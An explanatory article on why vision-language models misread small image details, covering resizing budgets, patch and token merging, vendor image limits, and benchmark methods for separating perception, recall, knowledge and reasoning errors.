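# Why vision-language models misread small details in images they are given

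## What happens to a small detail when a model is given an image?

A vision-language model is a language model that takes images as well as text as input. People use these models to read receipts and charts, operate software from screenshots, and ask questions about their own photographs. The best known, Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT series and Google's Gemini, are proprietary. Much of the research on how vision-language models work uses open models, especially Alibaba's Qwen series and the Shanghai AI Laboratory's InternVL, because anyone can download them and measure what happens inside them.

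Vision-language models can answer wrongly when a question depends on something a few pixels wide, such as a digit on a label or the color of a distant bag, even though a person who enlarges the same image can easily see the answer. The competing explanations all concern the stages an image passes through on its way into the model, and nearly every stage can degrade a small detail.

### From pixels to tokens

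A language model works on a sequence of tokens, which in text are words or parts of words, and it represents each token as a long list of numbers called a vector. It can't read pixels directly, so the visual part of a vision-language model has to turn an image into vectors of the same kind.

Before the model encodes an image, software resizes it to fit the pixel budget, the largest number of pixels the model accepts for one image. Smaller images pass through almost unchanged, and larger ones shrink. In *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?*, Ge, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguish the source image from the image the encoder received. Their main variable is the ratio of the two pixel counts, called the downsampling factor. The factor compares areas, so a factor of 17 means each side shrinks by a factor of only about 4. Shrinking replaces each group of neighboring pixels with a weighted average,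 and no later stage can restore the detail lost in the averaging.

The model then cuts the resized image into patches, which are squares usually 14 or 16 pixels on a side. A 16-pixel color patch contains 768 numbers (16 × 16 pixels, three color values each), which the first layer converts into one vector.

Those vectors enter the vision encoder, a neural network whose layers let the patches exchange information, so the vector for a patch of shoelace comes to carry something about the shoe as well. Developers commonly begin by training the encoder to match images to captions. According to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), the developers of Qwen2.5-VL did this first, then trained the encoder and language model together on questions about images. Captions rarely mention anything as small as a serial number. Kuaishou's *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) refers to a "supervision-granularity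 gap" between this kind of pretraining and the more detailed tasks that come later.

A large image yields thousands of patches, which would make the language model slow and expensive to run, so most models merge them. Qwen3.8 joins each block of 2 × 2 patches into a single visual token, the unit in which the language model receives the image, so each token covers 32 × 32 pixels. Some models merge more patches into each token. Gemma 3, Google's open model, resizes every image to 896 × 896 pixels and cuts it into 4,096 patches. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how it averages these down to 256 tokens, each covering 56 × 56 pixels.

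The last part of the visual half is the projector, a small network that converts the merged vectors to the size the language model takes as input. In Qwen, the merging layer also does this. The visual tokens then sit in the model's context alongside the text tokens, and the language model attends to both as it writes its answer one token at a time. This initial reading of the whole image is the first pass. Unless a tool supplies a crop or a second image, the model gets no other visual information.

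Fine detail that reaches the encoder becomes harder to recover as it passes through. The AllSpark Team's *ResVision* (2026) measured this in Qwen3.8 by training simple linear decoders to rebuild a 32 × 32 pixel block of the image from the vectors at successive stages. Straight after the patch layer, a decoder could recover patterns as fine as the pixel grid allows, 16 repetitions per token. At the end of the encoder, the decoder's R² had fallen to 0.50 by 0.77 repetitions per token, a pattern that repeats about every 42 pixels. The team also showed the encoder pairs of striped squares that differed only in having their light and dark stripes swapped. At two stripe cycles per token, the vectors for the two squares were very different after the patch layer (a cosine distance of 1.42, where 2 means opposite) but nearly the same at the end of the encoder (0.07). The language model may get more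 out of a token than a linear decoder does, so the cutoff shows that finer patterns are harder to recover, not necessarily that they are gone.

### One label, followed through

Suppose someone photographs the inside of a fridge with a phone. The photo is 4,000 × 3,000 pixels, and a date label on a tub of yogurt is 40 pixels wide and reads "12 JUN". That is six characters, counting the space, so each is between six and seven pixels wide, which is small but legible to a person who zooms in.

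If the photo is given to a model with a limit of 0.8 megapixels, one of the settings Ge and colleagues used in their experiments, its pixel count falls by a factor of 12 / 0.8 = 15. Each side shrinks by the square root of that, about 3.9, leaving an image of roughly 1,033 × 775 pixels. The label is now about 10 pixels wide, and each character is less than two pixels wide.

With 28-pixel tokens, as in Qwen2.5-VL, the label fills about a third of one token's width. That token also has to represent the tub, the lid and perhaps a bit of shelf. A label 10 pixels wide will straddle two horizontally adjacent tokens in more than a third of its possible positions, and then neither token holds the whole date. The AllSpark Team measured a related effect by sliding a 14-pixel pattern from the middle of one token to the middle of the next. The first token's similarity to its starting value fell from 1.00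 to 0.68.

Finding how small a label can get before models misread it requires measurement, and researchers disagree about whether this kind of shrinkage explains most of the errors.

### Two ways of fitting an image in

Early vision-language models typically resized every image to a fixed 224 or 336 pixels a side, which kept computation low but hurt their performance on documents and charts (Li, Sleem and colleagues, 2026, *The Last Visible Pixel*). LLaVA-1.5, a widely studied example, pads every image to a square, resizes it to 336 × 336 pixels and passes 576 tokens to the language model. At that size, the whole label from the fridge would be about three pixels wide.

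Current open models mostly follow one of two policies. One, used by Qwen, is dynamic resolution. The software keeps the image's proportions, rounds each side to a multiple of the token size, and shrinks the image only if it exceeds the budget, so larger images produce more visual tokens. Each token covers 28 × 28 pixels in Qwen2.5-VL and 32 × 32 in Qwen3-VL. Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 uses the same type of policy. Its developers argue that keeping the original proportions preserves layout and fine text, which resizing to a fixed shape easily distorts.

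InternVL's encoder accepts only tiles of 448 × 448 pixels. The software picks the grid of tiles whose proportions are closest to those of the image, stretches the image to fill that grid, cuts it up, and adds a 448 × 448 thumbnail of the whole image. Each tile starts as 32 × 32 patches, which a rearrangement called pixel shuffle compresses into 16 × 16, or 256 tokens (*Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models*, 2026). The encoder processes each tile separately, so it encodes an object on the border between two tiles as two separate fragments. Only the thumbnail shows the object whole, at a much smaller size.

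The stretching also distorts small details. At 0.8 megapixels, InternVL3 gets four tiles. If these form a 2 × 2 square, the fridge photo is resized to 896 × 896 pixels, shrinking about 4.5 times in width but only 3.3 times in height. The date label ends up nine pixels wide, with its characters squeezed sideways.

Zhao, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Error Yields to Scale*, ran 26 Qwen and InternVL models on four high-resolution benchmarks. They resized the input images to various sizes from 224 pixels up to 8K and left each model's own image processing unchanged. As the images grew, the number of visual tokens rose steeply for Qwen and hardly changed for InternVL. So with a fixed amount of computing power, Qwen gained more from extra visual tokens and InternVL more from a larger language model. Giving InternVL a higher-resolution image can therefore make little difference to what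 its language model receives. In Ge and colleagues' experiments, InternVL3 took at most 12 tiles per image, and even at that setting its first pass had 2.8 times fewer pixels than the source.

### What the companies publish

The main public information about how proprietary models process images is in the companies' developer guides. Li and colleagues noted in June 2026 that companies disclose no standard internal image resolution for these models, only outer constraints such as file sizes and token budgets. The current guides from Anthropic and OpenAI are fairly exact about resizing, but Google's is not.

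Anthropic's *Vision* defines a visual token as a block of 28 × 28 pixels and sets two limits on every image. Claude 4.7 and later models accept up to 2,576 pixels on the longer side and 4,784 visual tokens. All other Claude models accept up to 1,568 pixels on the longer side and 1,568 visual tokens. An image that exceeds either limit is scaled down proportionally until it meets both. A 4K screenshot (3,840 × 2,160 pixels) becomes 2,576 × 1,449 on the newer models and 1,456 × 819 on the older ones, which reduces the number of pixels by factors of about 2.2 and 7.

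An image can exceed the token limit even when both its sides are within the pixel limit. Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* gives the example of an A4 page scanned at 1,075 × 1,520 pixels. Both sides are under 1,568 pixels, but the page needs 39 × 55 = 2,145 tokens, so on the older models it shrinks to 924 × 1,307 and its print becomes about a seventh smaller. This happens without warning unless the developer sets an option that rejects oversized images. Anthropic also warns that Claude may make mistakes on images under 200 pixels and may give only approximate counts of many small objects.

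OpenAI measures images in patches of 32 × 32 pixels and lets the developer choose a level of detail. For GPT-6 Astra, the "low" setting fits the image into 512 × 512 pixels and "high" allows 2,500 patches. The default, "original", leaves the image at full size unless a side exceeds 65,535 pixels. An image that still needs more than 30,000 patches causes an error. OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator* gives the example of a 6,000 × 6,000 image on GPT-5.6, which needs 35,344 patches at full size. The "original" setting rejects this image, while "high" shrinks it to 2,500 patches, about a fourteenth as many. OpenAI recommends "original" for reading text and finding small objects, and also advises developers to enlarge small text in the image.

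Google's *Media resolution* lists limits of approximately 280, 560, 1,120 or 2,240 tokens per image for Gemini 3 and Gemini 4, with 1,120 as the default. According to Google's *Image understanding*, Gemini 3 replaced an older method, Pan and Scan, with a variable-length token sequence. Google doesn't state there how many pixels a token covers or what size the image shrinks to, so readers can't work out from these pages how wide the yogurt label is when Gemini receives it.

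For the others, the published rules allow the calculation.

| Model and setting | Fridge photo after resizing (pixels) | Width of the label (pixels) | Label as a share of one token's or patch's width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL with a 0.8-megapixel budget | 1,033 × 775 | 10 | 0.37 |
| Claude, models before 4.7 | 1,269 × 952 | 13 | 0.45 |
| GPT-6 Astra, "high" | about 1,830 × 1,370 | 18 | 0.57 |
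| Claude 4.7 and later | 2,212 × 1,659 | 22 | 0.79 |
| GPT-6 Astra, "original" | 4,000 × 3,000 | 40 | 1.25 |
| Gemini 4, all settings | not published | not published | not published |

So the same photo can lose nine tenths of its pixels in one product and none in another, and within one product the outcome can depend on a setting the user never sees. The table does not measure accuracy. None of the three companies' guides explains how the vision encoder processes a patch, what it was trained on, or how much fine detail survives in a finished token. Outsiders can't test Claude, GPT or Gemini the way the AllSpark Team tested Qwen3.8, because that kind of test requires access to the model's internal vectors.

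### Four ways to get the yogurt wrong

On 14 June, the owner of the fridge asks the model, "Is the yogurt still in date?" The label reads 12 June, so the right answer is no, but the model answers yes. At least four faults could cause this mistake.

The model may have misread "12 JUN" on the label as "18 JUN". Such a misreading is a perception error, in which the model misreports what is visible in the image.

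Perhaps the owner has sent a fridge photo every week, and the model took the date from last week's photo, which showed a different tub. The model read that photo correctly but failed to find or retain the right image among earlier or stored material, so this is a recall error.

The model may also have read "12 JUN" correctly from the right photo but assumed it was still May because it didn't know today's date. That is a knowledge error, where the model reads the image correctly but lacks, or cannot access, a fact from outside it.

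If the model read the label correctly and knew today's date but still wrongly concluded that two days remained, it made a reasoning error.

The reply is the same in each case, so any test that marks only final answers gives the same score. The remedies have little in common. A sharper image might fix the first fault but would not help a model that has the wrong date for today.

### The puzzle

Vision-language models can misread a small detail even when they have only one image to search and the question asks only about what is visible in it. Ge and colleagues measured this in three open models of modest size on V\*, a benchmark of 191 questions about small objects in large photographs. When the models' first pass used an image with 17 times fewer pixels than the source, they answered 48 to 59% of the questions correctly. Adding an enlarged crop of the right region from the original photo,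 a test condition known as an oracle zoom, raised this to between 91 and 95%. Lost pixels don't fully explain the errors, because the two Qwen models reached only 79 to 84% when they received the photos at full resolution. Adding the crop still raised those scores by 11 to 15 points, although it contained no new pixels. The AllSpark Team describe a similar error with a photograph of 1,152 × 750 pixels. One shoe in it, 63 pixels across, has four visible white stripes, but the model counted three. When the team enlarged the whole photograph fourfold, which added no information, the model counted four.

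## How can a test tell failing to see from failing to remember?

Each question on V\* comes with a single photograph, so the model doesn't have to retrieve an earlier image. In ordinary use, it often does. People send photos over weeks of conversation, agents collect hundreds of screenshots, and a question may be about a detail that appeared once, much earlier. If the model answers wrongly, it may have failed to recall the detail or misread the image. Researchers who test long-term memory need to know which, or they will count misreadings as memory failures.

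### Three conditions, two subtractions

The usual method is to ask the same question several times, giving the model more help each time. Suppose someone has sent a photo of their fridge every week for a year and asks whether the yogurt is still in date.

In the search condition, the model receives the whole year of photos and messages, or whatever a memory system retrieves from them, and has to find the right photo. In the oracle-evidence condition, the tester gives the model this week's photo, so it doesn't have to search. In the stated-detail condition, the tester gives it the photo and also states in text that the label reads 12 June.

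If the model answers correctly once it is given the right photo, the original mistake was a recall error. If it answers correctly only when the tester spells out the label, it had misread the photo, which is a perception error. If it still answers incorrectly, it either lacks a fact, such as today's date, or has reasoned badly from what it knows. Over many questions, the increase in accuracy from each condition to the next estimates how common each type of error is. The numbers below are invented to show the arithmetic.

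| Condition | What the model receives | Correct answers out of 100 (invented) | What the gain over the previous row estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | The whole history | 44 | – |
| Oracle evidence | The right photo | 63 | Recall errors: 19 |
| Stated detail | The right photo and the label in words | 90 | Perception errors: 27 |

The ten questions still wrong at the end are left to knowledge and reasoning.

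*OmniMemBench* (2026) tests memory with synthetic conversations that run over many sessions and contain images, audio and video. In one of them, a memory system found the right picture, which shows a purple flagpole beside a pink flag, and passed it to Gemini 3 Flash. Asked for the flagpole's color, the model answered grey. The final score counts this as a failed memory question, although retrieval succeeded.

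The researchers traced two other failures in the same way. In one, a written description of a piece of music had left out the reggae-fusion rhythm and the male singer before anyone asked about them. In the other, a search over the original audio returned entries about reverb in general and missed the relevant clip. Tracing an answer through the system needs no subtraction, but three selected cases can't show how often each fault occurs.

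### What the subtraction assumes

Subtracting the scores in the invented table makes the model seem to misread more often than it forgets, but the same scores could arise if both faults were equally common. If the model fails to find the photo 30% of the time and fails to read the label 30% of the time, the failures are independent, and it answers 90% of the remaining questions correctly, it would score 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 44% in the search condition, 0.7 × 0.9 = 63% with oracle evidence and 90% with the detail stated. Subtraction counts a question with both faults as a perception error, because the model answers it correctly only after the tester has repaired both. Dividing the scores avoids this, since 44/63 and 63/90 are both 0.70, but it requires the failures to be independent. They may not be, because a photo whose label is hard to read may also be hard to find by its label.

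The subtraction also assumes that extra help never hurts. Xu, Li and Ma (2026), in *What Breaks in Multi-Image Schema Application?*, tested this assumption on GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Sonnet 5 with 72 puzzles of 16 synthetic images each. One image was a codebook that gave two-letter codes for colors and head shapes. Another showed two characters holding objects, and the other 14 were distractors. The model had to find the two characters, note their colors and head shapes, and write the matching codes in the right order.

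When Xu and colleagues added a written transcript of the codebook, 14 wrong answers became right and 27 right answers became wrong. Most of the losses were formatting mistakes. When formatting was ignored, 19 answers improved and 18 got worse, for a net gain of one. Reporting both gains and losses shows when a small difference between conditions hides many changed answers.

Their other intervention is close to a stated-detail condition. They kept all 16 images and described the two characters in words, in the order the question required. Average accuracy rose from 43% to 97%, and to 100% when they also added the codebook transcript. Reading the codebook and combining the codes was therefore not the main difficulty. But the description told the model which image to use, which characters mattered, what they looked like and in what order to list them. When the researchers asked only for the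 two characters' appearances, the models got both right 49% of the time. No condition supplied the character image without the distractors, so the experiment can't show how many failures came from not finding the right image and how many from not seeing its details.

Guessing narrows the gaps between scores on a multiple-choice test. If each question has four options, a model that can't read 40 labels will still get about ten of those questions right by luck, so only about 30 of the misreadings lower its score.

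Finally, some questions ask for the detail itself, such as what a label says, so stating it in words would reveal the answer. For these questions, errors with oracle evidence are the best estimate of perception errors, provided that the question is clear and the answer key is correct.

### When the right image gives too much away

Oracle evidence can also remove more of the task than the search for that evidence. *CrossModalQA* (Cai, Hong and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,863 questions that combine Wikipedia articles with images. Some require the solver to use facts from the text to identify what the question is about, then look at a picture of it. An invented example is "What color is the dome of the church where this architect is buried?" The solver has to identify the architect and the church before looking at the dome. A model given a photo of one church with a green dome can skip those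 steps and answer "green".

Cai and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. On questions that lead from text to an image, it answered 30% correctly with no evidence, 31% with the right articles, 67% with the right images and 64% with both. On questions that start from a visual clue, pass through text and end at another image, the figures were 37%, 39%, 75% and 70%. They conclude that the target image reveals something the model was meant to work out, which they call an oracle shortcut.

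The shortcut explains why the articles added nothing once the model had the image, but not why accuracy fell by two to five points when they were included, since the image was present in both cases. The extra text may have distracted the model. Part of the large gain from the oracle image comes from skipping reasoning steps rather than repairing recall, so the subtraction overstates recall errors and understates reasoning errors. GPT-4o is old, but a newer model could take the same shortcut because it comes from the way the questions are built.

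GPT-4o answered 30% of these questions correctly with no evidence, even though they ask about visible features. The test therefore needs a text-only check alongside the other conditions.

### MemEye

*MemEye* (Guo, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) is a test designed around how fine the visual detail needed to answer a question is. Its 371 questions are about conversations that span 221 sessions and contain 438 images, including photos of home renovations, dashcam frames, comic strips, advertisements and screenshots of card games. GPT-5.2 drafted the questions and a human annotator reviewed all of them.

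Each question has a label for the finest visual evidence it needs:

- Scene level covers the overall setting, such as the background behind a baby dinosaur climbing a tree.
- Region level covers an area within the image, such as which cabinet sample lies closest to a brass fitting on the floor.
- Instance level means telling one object from similar ones, such as recognizing the same cabinet sample in a later photo.
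- Pixel level covers small text, exact color, texture and counts, such as the number on an identification tag in a museum case.

"Pixel level" here describes the kind of detail and not its measured size. The exact shade of a large object would qualify.

The questions have a second label for how the model must use the evidence. Some require a single fact, some require several facts from different sessions, and some require the model to notice that a later image overrides an earlier one. Only 18 of the 136 pixel-level questions require a single fact. The other 118 test seeing together with combining or updating facts.

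Guo and colleagues put each candidate question through three filters, using GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.2 as test models and rotating the answer options through four orders. In the first, they gave the models the relevant dialogue with no image or caption. In the second, they replaced each image with a minimal caption that gave only its type, such as a room photo. In both of these filters, they flagged a question if both models answered it correctly in all four orders, because such a question does not need the image. In the third, they supplied the real images and the relevant dialogue, and flagged a question if both models scored no better than chance, meaning each was correct in at most one of the four orders. They revised, removed or relabeled the flagged questions.

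The table shows GPT-5.4-mini's scores on the open-ended version of the questions. GPT-5.2 graded the answers from 0 to 1 and could give partial credit, so a score of 0.63 does not mean that 63% of the answers were fully right.

| Finest evidence needed | Questions | Search: whole history with images | Search: ten retrieved dialogue rounds with images | Right rounds, text only | Oracle evidence: right rounds with images |
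|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 49 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| Region | 42 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.52 |
| Instance | 144 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.36 | 0.62 |
| Pixel | 136 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.63 |

In MemEye, giving the model the right images raised its score on pixel-level questions by 0.23 to 0.28, depending on the search method used as the baseline. This gain is the estimate of recall errors. Even with those images, the model missed 0.37 of the available credit. MemEye has no condition that states the needed detail for the model, so the 0.37 includes both perception errors and errors in combining or updating evidence.

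On the instance-level questions, by contrast, retrieval did almost as well as oracle evidence (0.61 against 0.62), so nearly all the lost credit came after the search. Retrieval did much worse on the pixel-level questions partly because most of them need several pieces of evidence. The retrieval system found every necessary round for 86% of the single-fact questions but only 41% of those that combine several facts.

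Some of the estimated recall gap may come from irrelevant material in the input. In a separate experiment on questions where later images replace earlier ones, GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.71 with only the latest, decisive image and 0.59 with only the outdated ones. The memory systems, which had to search, scored between 0.18 and 0.39, so a short, relevant input produced better answers than a full search even without the decisive image. The gain from oracle evidence therefore includes the benefit of a shorter input as well as that of having the right image.

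### Does the last filter hide perception errors?

Guo and colleagues filter the real-image questions to remove those that neither of two models could answer when given the evidence. Some of the removed questions are ambiguous, but others are clear and ask about details the models could not make out. The removal is deliberate, because a question that a model can't answer from the image can't be used to test its memory. GPT-5.4-mini is both one of the two filtering models and the main model in the experiments, so the filter directly raises its oracle score. The 0.37 of lost credit is therefore too low as an estimate of how often the model fails on such questions in general.

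The filter is loose, though. If both models guessed at random and independently in each of the four orders, there would be about a 45% chance that at least one got two or more right and the question stayed in. Many questions about details the models can't see may therefore remain. A model that always chose the same letter would be right in exactly one order, which is too few to keep the question.

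The filter may also explain why the oracle score in the table is higher for pixel-level questions than for region-level ones, even though pixel-level evidence is finer. If the filter removed more of the pixel-level questions, because those were the hardest to see, the remaining ones would look easier than a fair sample.

A small human check suggests that unclear questions don't cause most of the remaining errors. Three people answered a sample of the multiple-choice questions using the same evidence as the model. They were nearly perfect on the single-fact questions, while GPT-5.4-mini got 86% of all such questions right. On questions that involve later updates, the people's majority answer was right 81% of the time and the model's 70%, so ambiguity or difficulty in the questions accounts for more of the errors there. The model also did worse on the single-fact questions when it had to write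 its own answer, scoring only 0.67.

### Captions as a control

Another way to check whether a question needs its image is to replace the image with a caption. If the model does as well with the caption as with the image, the test does not show that it can see. MemEye's filter uses minimal captions for this check. For the main experiments, Guo and colleagues used long captions written by GPT-5.2 and compared memory systems that stored captions with systems that stored the images.

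Images raised scores by an average of 0.08 on the instance-level and pixel-level questions, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.04 to 0.12. On the scene-level and region-level questions the gain was 0.02, and the interval included zero. On the pixel-level questions alone, scores rose by 0.04 and 0.03 in two of the matched pairs of systems and fell slightly in the third. Storing the original image does not help much if the system fails to retrieve it or the model misreads it.

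These gaps depend on how the captions are written. Guo and colleagues repeated part of the comparison, on 120 questions, with captions by GPT-5.4-mini, which was instructed to record small text, exact colors and other fine attributes. On pixel-level questions, the advantage of retrieving images over retrieving captions shrank from 0.22 to 0.09. A caption this thorough can contain the answer, which turns the control into a stated-detail condition, except that the captioning model may have misread the image. A caption that calls a purple flagpole grey would carry the mistake into every later answer.

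Captions and dialogue can also leak answers when a test is built. If a user uploads a photo and the assistant replies with a remark about the purple flagpole, any model that reads the conversation can answer without the image. *OmniMemBench* keeps the full description of each file out of the dialogue, and the speakers refer to it only in neutral terms, such as a photo from a hiking trip. The paper then tested four models on the text alone, with all media removed. On the five question types that depend most on the media, Gemini 3.1 Pro's average fell from 0.75 to 0.12, and the highest text-only average was GPT-5.5's 0.21.

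The remaining question types were easier to answer without the media. When the media were removed, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose from 0.55 to 0.87 on questions where the correct response is to decline, and fell only from 0.64 to 0.59 on summaries. An overall average that includes these types counts answers that needed no image.

In that study, on questions that need a single fact, a simple text search over captions scored 0.98 with Gemini 3 Flash writing the answers, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.82 when given all the original media. The gap may partly reflect leakage, because the question writers asked about details recorded in each file's description, and a system that stores similar descriptions may already have the answer in words. The search also gave its model a much shorter input, so the higher score does not show that captions preserve visual details better than the images do.

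### Frontier models with the right sessions in hand

Most of these experiments used small or older models. In *M3Exam*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave oracle evidence to eight leading American and Chinese models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All three now have successors. The test has 5,150 questions about synthetic conversations between users and an assistant, with 1,799 attached images and other files.

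The researchers gave the models the full sessions containing the evidence, including images and rendered PDF pages. A session averages about 13 exchanges and seven or eight files, so the models still had to find the right image among several. This setup falls between the search condition and what MemEye calls oracle evidence.

Overall scores ran from 0.44 for Grok 4 to 0.55 for GLM-5.1. Half of each score came from a language model's judgment of the answer and half from exact matches and shared words, so a correct answer in different words loses credit. The researchers also tested one of the eight models, ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0, with the entire conversation instead of the right sessions. Giving it the right sessions raised its scores by only 0.03 to 0.05, depending on the metric, compared with as much as 0.20 for the much smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B. So for Doubao-Seed-2.0, finding the right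 session accounted for little of the lost credit, and most of the errors remained when it was given the right sessions.

But those remaining errors can't all count as perception errors, because one type of question asks the model to infer something the user never said. In one example, the user describes himself as newly hired and studies a training manual, and the expected answer is that he is a barista in training. A model that reads every image perfectly can still lose credit by answering "barista". Judged scores on these questions ranged from 0.38 to 0.71.

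Another type of question asks for the file name of the image that matches a description. The frontier models got 13 to 24% of these right, while a memory system running on Qwen2.5-VL-7B got 62%. A small model is unlikely to see that much better than the frontier models, so they probably had trouble connecting images with their file names.

The chart questions come closest to a test of seeing, because the researchers required the answer to be visible in an image or document page and absent from the dialogue. Judged scores ranged from 0.51 for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 0.73 for Claude Opus 4.6. Some questions also require ranking or simple arithmetic, and Claude Opus 4.6 falls under the lower of Anthropic's two image limits, so a dense PDF page may shrink before the model reads it. Huang and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to weaknesses in connecting text with images and in inferring intent.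 They did not test a version that stated the chart's values in words, so Claude Opus 4.6 could have lost credit on charts because of misread labels, bad arithmetic or strict grading.

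## How do errors of seeing differ from errors of knowledge and of reasoning?

A model given the right image can still make errors of seeing, knowledge or reasoning. Suppose someone photographs a moth and asks where the species lives. The model has to make out the wing markings, which takes sight, identify the species from them, which takes both sight and knowledge, and recall where that species lives, which takes knowledge. Other questions, such as whether a yogurt is still in date, also require reasoning. Each step depends on the one before it, so an early mistake can hide a weakness in a later step.

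### Four decisions about one photo

Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, tested these steps one at a time, using what they called an attribution tree, in which the result of each test decides which one comes next. Their questions covered celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings from the PopVQA dataset, and plants and animals from iNaturalist. To remove questions that could be answered from the text alone, they replaced each photo with a white canvas and dropped every question that any of their four models could still answer. They put the remaining 6,979 questions to Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.2 11B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B.

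The researchers first test whether the model recognizes the subject of the photo. They ask four yes-or-no questions, one with the true name and three with the names of other things of the same kind, such as other insects for a moth. The model passes if it accepts the true name and rejects the three wrong ones. A model that always says yes fails, and one that answers at random has a 1 in 16 chance of passing.

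The researchers next tested whether the model could still recognize a subject in a worse image. The photos in both datasets are mostly clear, so they made degraded copies of those whose subject the model had recognized. They applied blur, noise, JPEG compression and downsampling together, in four increasingly severe steps, and asked the model about the true name again after each step. They kept the first copy in which the model no longer recognized the subject.

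For clear photos with a recognized subject, the researchers then check whether the model answers the original question. If it doesn't, they keep the photo attached and ask again with the name filled in, so "What year was this actor born?" becomes "What year was Tom Cruise born?"

These decisions lead to five outcomes. The shares in the table are ranges across the four models.

| Outcome | What happened | Plant and animal questions | PopVQA questions |
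|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown entity | The model failed the name check | 6–26% | 9–23% |
| Unrecallable fact | It passed the check and answered wrongly, but answered correctly once the question named the subject | 13–21% | 14–21% |
| Unknown fact | It passed the check and answered wrongly both times | 51–64% | 37–38% |
| Success | It passed the check and answered correctly | 21% at most | 35% at most |
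| Visual-evidence failure | It recognized the subject in the original photo but not in a degraded copy | Left out, because the researchers created these cases | Left out |

With clear photos of a single subject, most failures came after the model had passed the recognition test. Both "fact" outcomes are knowledge errors. Vo and colleagues cite two 2025 studies that explain the unrecallable facts by suggesting that the model identifies the subject only in its later layers, too late to retrieve what it has learned about that subject. The tree has no branch for reasoning errors.

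### What the labels can and can't tell

Vo and colleagues warn that their labels describe how a model behaved in these tests, not why, and the same behavior can have different causes. They give the example of a subject that passes the recognition check although the model represents it too coarsely to answer the question. Telling a pale tussock moth from three unrelated insects, for instance, is easier than naming it unaided. If the model recognized the moth only roughly, putting its name in the question would make up for that too, and the error would be labeled an unrecallable fact although it began with recognition.

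The "unknown entity" label is similarly ambiguous. A model may reject the name "pale tussock moth" because it can't make out the markings or because it never learned what the name refers to. The degraded copies don't show which cause applies, because the researchers made them only from photos that the model had already recognized.

The researchers also tested whether the outcome could be predicted before the model writes an answer. For each decision, they trained a small classifier, called a probe, on the model's internal vectors. They scored the probes by the area under the precision-recall curve, which runs from 0 to 100. Random guessing scores roughly the percentage of cases that the probe is meant to detect.

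| Decision | Best probe | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model recognize the subject? | 86.7 | 74.5 |
| Did it fail because of a degraded image or an unknown subject? | 97.0 | 31.4 |
| Will it answer correctly? | 62.7 | 29.6 |
| Is the fact unknown or merely unrecallable? | 53.5 | 49.8 |

The probes for the first two decisions worked best on vectors from the end of the image, and those for the last two worked best on vectors from the end of the prompt. The probe that scored 97.0 could have done so by detecting noise, because every image in one class was noisy and blurred and those in the other class were clean. The 53.5 is close to chance, so these vectors give little indication of whether the model lacks a fact or has it but can't retrieve it.

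Finally, Vo and colleagues used the probes to choose a fix for each question, and GPT-5 carried it out. GPT-5 regenerated images that the probes identified as degraded, and it named and described subjects the tested model did not know. If the model could not recall a fact, GPT-5 rewrote the question to include the name the model had proposed. If the model did not know the fact, GPT-5 supplied one to three relevant facts. The tested model then answered again.

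Accuracy rose by 31 to 39 percentage points for every model on both datasets. It went from 5–12% to 40–47% on the plant and animal questions, and from 22–32% to 55–64% on PopVQA. In most cases the supplied facts contributed the largest share of the gain, which fits the finding that missing facts were the most common fault. But those facts may have contained the answer. And because the comparison is with models given no help at all, it doesn't show how much of the gain came from choosing the right fix for each question.

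### Do puzzle errors begin with reasoning?

Researchers often test for reasoning errors with puzzles that need no outside knowledge. The best known are from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). The solver sees a few pairs of colored grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. People find most of these puzzles easy, but vision-language models have done poorly on them, which many researchers took as evidence of weak reasoning. However, people also struggle when the same puzzle is written as rows of digits, so some of the difficulty lies in seeing the pattern.

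Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, split the task into two stages. In the first, a model describes each image in words without seeing the others. A solver can find the rule only by comparing images, so a description of one image can't reveal it. In the second stage, a model receives the images and their descriptions and solves the puzzle.

The experiment used three sets of puzzles. Mini-ARC is a simplified ARC. In Bongard-LOGO, the model decides which of two groups of drawings a new drawing belongs with, based on a shared concept. In ACRE, the model sees which objects make a board light up and predicts what a new combination would do. The models tested, GPT-4o and LLaVA-1.5, are now old, so the scores are useful mainly for comparing the two conditions.

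| Puzzles | Model | Images only | Images and the model's own descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ARC | GPT-4o | 8% | 20% |
| Bongard-LOGO | GPT-4o | 62% | 73% |
| ACRE | LLaVA-1.5 | 22% | 35% |

In another experiment, GPT-4o wrote the descriptions for ACRE and LLaVA-1.5 did the reasoning. Accuracy rose to 82.5%, compared with 93% for GPT-4o alone. LLaVA-1.5 could evidently do most of the reasoning when it had good descriptions of the images.

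Wang and colleagues also read the models' written reasoning on samples of the puzzles and classified each failure by the earliest step that went wrong. When the models had only the images, 103 of 120 failures began with a misperception. But this method doesn't count any reasoning error that would have followed. On the Mini-ARC sample, adding descriptions cut perception errors from 39 to 24, but reasoning errors rose from 5 to 13 and the models solved only seven more puzzles. Most failures therefore began with perception, but correcting it often left the puzzle unsolved.

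Wang and colleagues attribute the gain from descriptions entirely to better perception, because no description contains the rule. But the gain may have other causes. The prompts told the model to attend to objects, colors and shapes, the features these puzzles are built from, which may have helped it decide what was relevant as well as see it. Describing the images one by one also made the model write out more of its work before it answered.

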